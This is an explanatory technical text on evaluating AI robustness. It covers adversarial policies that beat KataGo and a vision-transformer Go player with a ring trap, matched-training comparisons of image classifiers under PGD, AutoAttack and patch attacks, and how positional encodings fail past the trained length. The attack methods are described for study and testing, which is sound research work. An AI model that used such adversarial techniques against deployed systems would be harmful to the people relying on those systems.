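Tseng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information in a single step. They kept KataGo's input features, output layers and search. The transformer learned only from games that it and two smaller transformers had played against themselves, so it couldn't have picked up the mistake by copying a convolutional program. Training took 563 GPU-days.

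The transformer had to be a strong player, because a weak one might lose to the attack for lack of skill. Its estimated rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits, just below the human record of 3877, and 3974 at 65,536 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals, and lost the other largely because of a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs too.

The win rates mentioned earlier come from two tests of this transformer. The original KataGo adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

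### What each number would have suggested alone

There were already two reasons to doubt that the transformer lacked the weakness and that convolution was to blame, though a tester who saw only the 2.5% would probably have reported both. That rate is close to the 3.5% and 6.1% for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are convolutional and do have the weakness. Also, an opponent that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against a player this strong. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the unchanged adversary wins by 86.5 to 130.5 points and loses by 261.5 to 337.5, on a board with 361 points. It gives up almost everything to set one trap, which occasionally works on the transformer too.

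A reader given only the 78% figure would know that the transformer is vulnerable, but not that the old attack had mostly stopped working. The drop matters to anyone whose attackers can't train against their program, because the new architecture would have protected them from the existing adversary, at least for a while.

The two rates come from different amounts of search, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly what the extra training achieved. More search generally makes the target harder to beat, so a comparison at equal visits would probably show a wider gap. The 78% and the 97% against KataGo also don't show that the transformer is more robust, because the same number of visits doesn't give both systems the same strength. KataGo's newer networks are superhuman at 64 visits, while the transformer needs tens of thousands.

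The transformer also fails in the same way as before, which a high win rate alone would not establish. In one game on the website, the new adversary claims the centre at move 17 and finishes its small group there by move 49. The transformer completes a ring around that group at move 248 and captures it at move 255, but the adversary plays back into the space and captures the whole ring at move 335. This adversary tends to make smaller inner groups and leave less open space than earlier versions of the attack. The Go expert who had beaten KataGo also used a ring to beat the transformer, which was playing at 65,536 visits.

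Tseng and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, training a small convolutional network with similar self-play settings. The adversary they had trained against the transformer easily beat this network too, so the extra training had not produced an attack that works only on transformers.

### What the experiment rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. They name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, since a program that only plays against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

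The experiment shows only that the weakness can arise without convolutional layers in the main body of the network. Convolution could still make it worse. The convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which hints at such an effect. The researchers suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust to the ring trick at a given strength.

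The experiment also had only one main transformer, which played worse than a convolutional network given the same computation per move. Its sixteen layers might be too few to trace a ring around a large board. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter, but the new adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards. The team also constructed a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board, and the transformer misjudged it at 512 visits. These results suggest that making the transformer slightly deeper would not help much, though a much deeper one or another architecture might still solve the problem.

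Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks seems to make a network less vulnerable. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that interleaves seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million human games for the same number of steps. On 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the attack probability was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the hybrid. Because the training was so closely matched, the difference is good evidence that architecture affects the attack probability.

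But those games come from an adversary that trained against KataGo, so the 23.91% is closer to a transfer result than to a fresh attack. The vision transformer looked even more robust, at 2.5%, before anyone retrained the adversary. The convolutional network's 70.44% is also hard to explain by self-play, because that network learned only from human games.

### Later versions of KataGo

An old attack can stop working without any change of architecture, as happened with KataGo. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

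The same thing happened the next year. KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 have the same convolutional architecture, but the training data gained positions from the latest attacks between those dates. The table compares Tseng and colleagues' results for these networks with those for the transformer.

| Target | Adversary | Target's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained against this network | 4,096 | 65% |
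| KataGo, May 2024 | The December adversary, unchanged | 4,096 | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Trained against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Trained against this network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer | The original KataGo adversary, unchanged | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Trained against this network | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra training data alone caused the drop from 65% to 3%, which is about as large as any drop a new architecture has produced in Go. In each case, a new attack brought the weakness back.

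Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to rings. There are too many combinations of ring size, inner group and neighbouring groups for examples to cover them all.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, switched to the project's strongest transformer network and reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. This undercuts the earlier impression that transformers are poorly suited to Go. The 2024 experiment therefore tested a much weaker kind of transformer player than the ones people now use. The 78% result shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but researchers would need to attack these newer networks afresh to learn how vulnerable they are.

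### Budget, starting point and stopping rule

Setting the compute budget for a fresh attack as a share of the target's training compute can mislead. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, but that was only 10 to 14% of KataGo's training compute, depending on the estimate. In absolute terms, the transformer took less compute to attack, provided the attacker already had the original adversary. It makes sense to report both the absolute figure and the percentage, and to say whether the total includes the compute for the attack used as a starting point.

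An attacker with as many resources as the target's developers could train an equally strong player and win half the games without exploiting any weakness. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues check whether the adversary beats the target, the target beats human players, and some of those humans beat the adversary. The adversary that beat the transformer is also very unlikely to have won by playing better Go, because it has about a million parameters and used 600 visits per move, while the transformer has 29 million parameters and used 65,536 visits.

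Starting from the old attack is the quickest way to learn whether the same weakness recurs, and beating the May 2024 network this way took only 293 GPU-days. But this starting point also biases the search towards that weakness. The adversary that beat the transformer could already build rings when its training began, so its success doesn't show that rings are the transformer's only weakness, or even its worst.

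To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues sometimes started from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned the ring trick. Against the December 2023 network, this produced a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and revives a dead enemy group. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Against another target, the same early version rediscovered rings. A tester with enough computation should therefore try starting from versions from both before and after the adversary learned the trick. Starting from a copy of the target seems less promising, since an adversary that began as KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps.

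Whatever its starting point, the adversary needs to win some early games to learn. In one run it was winning 3% of games against a target at 64 visits and wasn't improving. The team had more success when they started the target at 4 visits and raised the number as the adversary improved. They also found that differences between training and test settings could inflate the training win rate, by about 14 percentage points in the transformer run. The rate to report is the one from separate games, with the target set up as people would use it.

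The run against the transformer ended once the adversary was winning most games at 32,768 visits. When an attack hasn't succeeded, it is harder to decide when to stop, because progress can be sudden. The original adversary made almost no progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against KataGo with deep search.

A long plateau in an attack's progress doesn't prove that a network is safe either. Tseng and colleagues put one KataGo network through nine rounds of defensive training and then attacked it with two adversaries. One had started from the early version and levelled off after about 1,400 GPU-days, winning 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A tester with only that run might have concluded that deeper search made the network safe. The other adversary, which had trained through all the earlier rounds, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.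 Testers should fix the budget in advance, try several starting points, and, if they find nothing, report only that this much effort failed to find an attack.

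## Matching the training before comparing convolutional networks and transformers

If one model resists new attacks better than a model with a different architecture, but was also trained on more images, the results can't show whether its architecture or its training data made the difference. The best-documented case is a dispute over whether vision transformers resist adversarial images better than convolutional networks do.

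Most of the results below are robust accuracies, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack limits are in brightness levels per pixel, out of 255.

### The claims of 2021

Within a year of the vision transformer's appearance, several groups reported that it was harder to fool than convolutional networks. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found it at least as robust as ResNet convolutional networks when pre-trained on enough data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers withstand attacks better, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) found the same in a test on 1,000 images in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that transformers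 beat similar convolutional networks on six robustness datasets.

Comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers usually relied on whichever models were publicly available. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked such models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the model's error. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3 brightness levels, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, and 86.3% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When the limit was one level, it succeeded on 97.5% and 99.5%, respectively.

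That ViT-B/16 had about 86 million parameters (weights) and was pre-trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K. ResNet-50 had about 25 million parameters and was trained on only the 1.3 million images of ordinary ImageNet. Benz and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary ImageNet alone, and the attack succeeded on 68.3% of images. The extra data therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, but model size and training method still differed. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

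### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected to these mismatches and compared two more closely matched models, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ordinary ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the models reached nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.9% and 76.8%.

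The two training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used SGD, the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations. RandAugment distorts images at random, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Without these augmentations, DeiT-S overfits and loses a lot of accuracy.

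The first test used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most about a quarter of a brightness level, DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 17.8%. With a limit of four levels, which is usual for ImageNet, both scored 0%.

Bai and colleagues then gave both models adversarial training and attacked them again with a limit of four levels.

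| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. GELU is a smooth version that transformers normally use. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU closed the entire nine-percentage-point gap under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that found ReLU's corner weakens adversarial training.

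An activation function is a fixed feature of the layers, so GELU belongs to the architecture by the definition used here, although the paper describes it as part of the transformer's training recipe. The experiment shows that this gap came from a component that either family can use, not from attention or convolution. Because that component is architectural, the experiment doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

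The transformer kept its advantage on unfamiliar images that nobody had altered to fool a particular model. Bai and colleagues used three test sets: ImageNet-A, which consists of difficult real photographs; ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise to images; and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes the original textures but keeps the shapes.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
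|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Better training narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and neither did training one model to imitate the other. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, more than twice the 4.5% of the ResNet-50 it imitated. Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid that feeds the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than DeiT-S.

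They conclude that the transformer's advantage comes mainly from its "self-attention-like architectures". This is reasonable, though the hybrid added whole transformer blocks, which contain more than attention. The size of the advantage also depends on which models are compared. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-101 scored 17.6%. The two had similar accuracy on ordinary images, although ResNet-101 used twice as many parameters.

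### Why another fair comparison disagreed

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs each, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). Only the optimiser differed, because transformers fail to train properly with SGD. Contrary to both of Bai and colleagues' findings, transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks, and convolutional networks were more robust to natural corruptions.

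The disagreement about natural corruptions comes largely from the augmentation. The shared recipe used light augmentation, which suited convolutional networks. With it, ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% accuracy on ordinary images and ResNet-50 reached 76.3%. On ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. Tang and colleagues calculate these scores by subtracting the error from 100, so higher is better.

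Tang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with the usual recipe for vision transformers. Its ordinary accuracy rose to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score to 41.5, level with ResNet-50. They used this model to study adversarial training and didn't revise their ranking, but the improvement suggests that the transformer's earlier poor result was mostly due to its training recipe.

The two studies disagree less about adversarial attacks than their conclusions suggest. Both found that, without adversarial training, transformers do better than convolutional networks when the limit is tiny. With a limit of half a brightness level, Tang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 withstood the worst of their attacks 22.3% of the time with the light recipe and 18.7% with its own, but with a limit of two levels, both figures fell below 0.1%. Bai and colleagues found a similar small lead, but based their conclusion on adversarially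 trained models and a limit of four levels. Ordinary image files can't store a change of half a level, so the lead at tiny limits has little practical value.

Tang and colleagues also found that Swin, a vision transformer that applies attention within local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network. It did better than other transformers on natural corruptions and worse under attack.

### Adversarial training needs its own recipe

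Strong augmentation helps vision transformers in ordinary training, but it can make adversarial training fail. Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a DeiT-S with its usual augmentations, and it reached only about 4% robust accuracy against a short PGD attack. When they increased augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, the model reached about 44%.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, went further and dropped strong augmentation. They also gradually raised the attack limit over the first ten epochs and used ten times the usual weight decay. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of four levels.

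| Model | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (transformer, 22 million parameters) | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer, 26 million) | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, 29 million) | Training failed | 44.4% |

For XCiT-S12, a variant with modified attention, changing the augmentation accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacked images are already hard to learn from, so distorting them further uses up the network's capacity for little benefit. In ordinary training the same models did better with the usual recipe, so a recipe that works well for one purpose may not work for the other.

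These results could support opposite conclusions about which architecture is more robust. With the usual recipe, XCiT-S12 scored lower than Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU, which reached 35.5%. With the light recipe, it scored six points higher than the ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, scored higher than both.

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, arrived at a different recipe, so no single one is best for transformers, even within adversarial training. They worked mainly with two small datasets and started from pre-trained models. Their ViT-B needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Without it, robust accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks. They also preferred SGD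 to AdamW and kept MixUp and CutMix, which Debenedetti and colleagues dropped.

Mo and colleagues then compared transformers trained with this recipe to convolutional networks trained the default way. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, ResNet-50 scored 49.0% and a Swin transformer of similar size scored 44.0%. On Imagenette, which has larger images from ten ImageNet classes, the Swin transformer scored 71.8% and ResNet-50 scored 61.0%. Since only the transformers had a recipe tuned for them, some of the Swin transformer's lead on Imagenette may come from the tuning.

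### One recipe for both, or the best for each?

Bai and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of training recipe matters. When they adversarially trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe instead of its own, its robust accuracy against 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. ResNet-50 with GELU scored 40.3% with that same recipe, so it would appear about eight points more robust than DeiT-S if both models used it, but equally robust if each model used its own. Using DeiT-S's recipe for both might not allow a comparison at all, because AdamW made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable.

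Training both architectures with the same recipe shows what happens if a team swaps the network and changes nothing else in training. This comparison can be unfair because most recipes were developed for one architecture. Giving each architecture its best recipe comes closer to showing whether a weakness comes from the architecture, but the result then depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for each recipe. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on a subset of ImageNet while developing their recipe, but took their main ResNet-50 result from Bai and colleagues.

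If the budget allows, it's best to train both architectures with both recipes and give each the same number of tuning runs. If one architecture is more robust under both recipes, the architecture itself is probably the reason. If the order changes with the recipe, the tester should report all four results instead of naming a winner. A training run that collapses shows that the recipe doesn't work for that network, but it isn't evidence of how vulnerable a properly trained version would be.

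### Patches, frequencies and other differences in kind

Two models can have the same robust accuracy against small changes to every pixel and still differ on other attacks. For example, a convolutional network and a vision transformer may differ on attacks confined to a few patches of the image, since vision transformers process images in patches.

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S, a transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of an image with four patches built from a set of textures. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. However, DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that also pastes pieces of other images into an image. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%. With the same three augmentations as DeiT-S it scored 48.6%, and with CutMix and RandAugment it scored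 52.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. At least for this attack, the gap was therefore due to augmentation rather than architecture.

The two architectures also differ in which image frequencies attacks exploit. Low frequencies are broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies are fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks work mainly through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in vision transformers. This fits Aldahdooh and colleagues' finding that defences which mainly remove high frequencies did not help plain vision transformers. A filter that protects a convolutional network may therefore do little to protect a transformer.

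Transformers also seem to have their own weakness. Mondal and Jagtap report that vision transformers, including Swin, lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attack alters the phase of an image's frequencies, which determines where its patterns line up.

In a toy experiment, Benz and colleagues trained models on two images, one of a vertical stripe and one of a horizontal stripe. Attacks on the convolutional network repeated the stripe across the whole image, probably because such a network looks for the same pattern everywhere. Attacks on the transformer consisted of square blocks, probably because it cuts the image into patches. Fooling the convolutional network also took the smallest alteration. But Benz and colleagues describe the link between the convolutional network's design and its vulnerability as vague, and an experiment with two training images is weak evidence.

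### The rankings in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2021 and 2022 are now well behind the best. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image classifiers mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the ranking is itself somewhat out of date. When Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, checked the project in August 2025, the last change was dated 31 March. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models in four of RobustBench's rankings, and the newest were from 2024.

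A Swin transformer leads the ImageNet ranking with 59.7%, at a limit of four levels. The fairest comparisons are between models from the same research group. Two groups in the ranking trained both transformers and convolutional networks: Liu and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), and Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023).

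| Group and model size | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, large | Swin-L, 59.6% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, medium | Swin-B, 56.2% | ConvNeXt-B, 55.8% |
| Singh and colleagues, medium | ViT-B, 54.7% | ConvNeXt-B, 56.1% |
| Singh and colleagues, small | ViT-S, 48.1% | ConvNeXt-T, 49.5% |

The gaps are at most 1.5 points and favour the transformer in one group and the convolutional network in the other. Scores for a single model can vary by more than that. For example, the ranking gives one convolutional network 73.1% on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel lists it at 75.3%.

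Singh and colleagues also found that small design changes had a significant effect, especially when a few convolutional layers replaced the input layer that cuts the image into patches. All four of their models in the table have this change, so their vision transformers contain some convolution.

On CIFAR-10, the best convolutional network scores 73.7% with a limit of eight levels, while the highest-ranked pure transformer, in 43rd place, scores 57.6%. But that transformer is from 2022 and the leader is from 2024, and several of the highest-ranked networks also trained on extra images from generative models. The gap may reflect where researchers have put their effort as much as the architectures.

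Mismatched training is still common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four adversarially trained classifiers. Its ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, while its ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. If ResNet-101 behaves differently from ConvNeXt, the reason could be its older design or its training.

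Researchers have also begun to compare newer designs under matched training. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) used the same method to pre-train image models based on standard attention, Mamba and linear attention, which approximates standard attention with less computation. Standard attention did best on ordinary images, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Mamba remained competitive on several sets of unfamiliar images. These tests were not adversarial, though, and the dispute over vision transformers shows that an advantage on unfamiliar images may not carry over to attacks.

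### What to match, and how a mismatch shows

1. Match the number of parameters. Larger versions of one design are usually more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT rose from 41.8% to 47.6% as it grew from 26 to 104 million parameters. If a larger model from the losing family catches up with the winner, size may explain the gap.
2. Match the compute, including the length of training. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 4.5% on ImageNet-A with a 100-epoch version of DeiT-S's recipe and 8.8% with the full 300-epoch version. A gap that keeps shrinking as training continues suggests that one model hadn't finished learning.
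3. Match the data, including any pre-training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 50.2, but ResNet-50's only from 41.4 to 42.7. A mismatch shows when the order changes once both models get the same extra data.
4. Match the augmentation, or tune it separately for each model. The warning sign is a lead that appears mainly on inputs resembling the augmentation, as with CutMix and patch attacks.
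5. Match small components such as the activation function and the input layer if the claim is about attention or convolution. If swapping one of them closes the gap, the claim was too broad.
6. Match accuracy on ordinary images and, as in a transfer test, attack only images that both models get right. With a limit of a tenth of a level, Benz and colleagues' largest ImageNet-only transformer misclassified 44.9% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 35.8%. But the transformer already got 20.8% wrong without an attack, against 7.0% for ResNet-50, so the attack itself did more damage to ResNet-50.
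7. Match the attack strength, and use several attacks and limits. If both models score close to 0% or close to their normal accuracy, the test can't separate them. A ranking that changes with the attack is another warning. Tang and colleagues found DeiT ahead of ResNeXt, a convolutional network, with a PGD limit of half a level, and behind it with a limit of two.

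## How positional encodings behave beyond the trained length

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained transformers with four positional encodings, keeping the layers, data, training recipe and random seed the same. The encoding strongly affected how far beyond its training length each model could go.

The formulas behind these encodings also make it possible to calculate where a model will meet positions or angles that training didn't cover.

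### The formulas

Without positional encoding, a query token at position n with content xₙ has the query vector q = W_Q xₙ, and a key token at an earlier position t with content xₜ has the key vector k = W_K xₜ. Their matching score is q · k, leaving aside the division by √d. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) describe each encoding by how it affects this score.

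| Encoding | Matching score |
|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | q · k |
| Learned absolute | W_Q(xₙ + pₙ) · W_K(xₜ + pₜ) in the first layer, with a trained vector p for each position |
| Sinusoidal | The same, but the vector for position j consists of sin(ωᵢ j) and cos(ωᵢ j), with ωᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d) |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Rₙq · Rₜk, where Rₙ rotates the i-th pair of numbers in the vector by the angle nθᵢ |
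| ALiBi | q · k − m(n − t), with a fixed slope m for each attention head |
| T5 | q · k + b, with a trained number b for each range of distances |

A learned absolute encoding adds one trained vector to the first token, another to the second, and so on. The sinusoidal encoding replaces the trained vectors with a fixed pattern of waves. Some waves change quickly from one token to the next, and others change slowly over thousands of tokens. Their formula gives a vector for any position, however high.

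Rotary encoding, which most current open language models use, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional vector, and rotates it by a fixed angle per token. The angle ranges from one radian (about 57 degrees) for the fastest pair to roughly a ten-thousandth of that for the slowest.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows linearly with the distance between the two tokens. In a model with eight heads, the slopes of this penalty are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The score for a token 100 places back therefore drops by 50 in the head with the steepest slope and by about 0.4 in the head with the shallowest.

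The T5 encoding, named after the language model that introduced it, sorts distances into 32 buckets and learns one number for each. Distances from 0 to 15 have a bucket each, and longer distances share wider and wider buckets. All distances of 128 tokens or more share the last bucket, so every distance has a trained value.

A model without positional encoding (NoPE) can still recover the order of its tokens from the causal mask. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this by construction. If one head attends equally to all tokens so far, and the value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, the head outputs 1/t at position t, which the rest of the layer can convert into a position. The proof shows that a solution exists, but not that training finds it. The attention patterns of their trained NoPE models most resembled those of models with the T5 encoding.

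### Why the rotary score depends only on distance

The derivation takes two lines:

score = (Rₙq)ᵀ(Rₜk) = qᵀRₙᵀRₜk

= qᵀRₜ₋ₙk

The second line holds because transposing a rotation reverses it. Turning back n steps and then forward t steps is the same as turning t − n steps, so the result depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

A rule such as "attend to the token three places back" therefore works equally well at position 10 and at position 10,000. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that a model will handle distances that did not occur in training, such as a distance of 9,000 for a model trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens.

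### Absolute positions that get no training

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves why learned absolute encodings fail on longer inputs. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, the model's training error doesn't depend on the vector for position 17, so that vector's gradient is zero at every step. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. Either way, the vector contains no information about the task.

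Giving the later positions some training helps, though the usual variations in training don't. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) describes training models on short sequences with position numbers drawn from a larger range. One such model, trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens, did well on lengths from 41 to 500. The failure of learned absolute encodings therefore depends on ordinary training as well as on the encoding.

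Sinusoidal encodings define a vector for every position, but this helps very little beyond the trained length. Press and colleagues found that a sinusoidal model could not handle sequences more than a few dozen tokens longer than those it was trained on. The formula supplies a vector for position 2,000, for example, but the layers that use it were trained only on vectors for earlier positions.

Leaving out the encoding doesn't remove the problem either. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that models without positional encodings (NoPE) form their own position vectors internally. Past the trained length, these vectors move outside the range they had in training, and the attention pattern tends to collapse. The 1/t construction, in which a head outputs 1/t at position t, suggests how this could happen. After training on 1,000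 tokens, the smallest output the later layers have received is 0.001, but at position 2,000 the head outputs 0.0005.

### Rotary angles outside the trained range

For rotary encoding, the unfamiliar inputs are angles. A typical model might have a base of 10,000, a head size of 128 and training sequences of 8,192 tokens.

1. A head size of 128 gives 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. Pair i turns by θᵢ = 10,000^(−i/64) radians per token.
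2. The slowest pair turns by 10,000^(−63/64), or about 0.0001155 radians per token.
3. Over 8,192 tokens that comes to 0.95 radians, about 54 degrees. Over 16,384 tokens it comes to 1.89 radians, about 108 degrees.
4. A full turn is 2π, or about 6.283 radians. To complete one within 8,192 tokens, a pair must turn by at least 6.283/8,192, or about 0.000767 radians per token.
5. Solving 10,000^(−i/64) = 0.000767 gives i ≈ 49.8. Pairs 0 to 49 complete at least one turn in training, and pairs 50 to 63, which is 14 of the 64, never do.

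A longer text only repeats angles from training in the first 50 pairs, but it produces new angles in the other 14. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) points out that the slowest pairs multiply parts of the query and key only by non-negative sines and cosines during training, but that longer texts introduce negative ones. In the example, the cosine of the slowest pair falls from 1 to 0.58 over the trained length and reaches −0.32 at twice that length. A term that always raised a matching token's score during training can therefore lower it on longer texts.

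*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the slow pairs also keep rotary encoding from being purely relative. If a pair never completes a turn, its angle relative to the first token is different at every position. The network can use this angle to work out absolute positions, and may come to rely on it.

Rotation angles that a model did not see in training can make its predictions much worse. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested a LLaMA model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the next token. On books, the model's perplexity was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

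To explain this, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve built from the rotary sines and cosines to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048. The fitted scores stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. Training keeps the scores reasonable only at the distances it includes.

This also helps to explain a failure that the distance rule alone would not predict. Chen and colleagues note that such a model can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900, a distance of only 100, which is familiar from training. Softmax weighs the evidence's score against every other token's, so a few extreme scores at unfamiliar distances could draw most of the attention away from the evidence.

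Chen and colleagues also found that the curve stayed moderate outside the range when they penalised large coefficients in the fit. They suggest that a similar penalty during training might prevent the explosion in a real model, but they didn't test this. If it worked, the size of the failure would depend on how the model was trained as well as on the encoding.

### How much the unseen angles explain

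*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) turns the count of completed turns into a "critical dimension", which *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) gives as

critical dimension = 2⌈(d/2) · log_β(T/2π)⌉

where d is the head size, β the base, T the training length, and the brackets mean rounding up. The example gives 100 of 128 numbers, or 50 pairs, which matches the count above.

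A smaller base makes the pairs turn faster, so it would solve the problem if unseen angles were its only cause. With a base of 500 and the same head size, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* reports that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with a base of 500 on 16,000-token texts allowed contexts of almost a million tokens. It also reports that bases above 10,000 helped, and that 10,000 itself was the worst choice.

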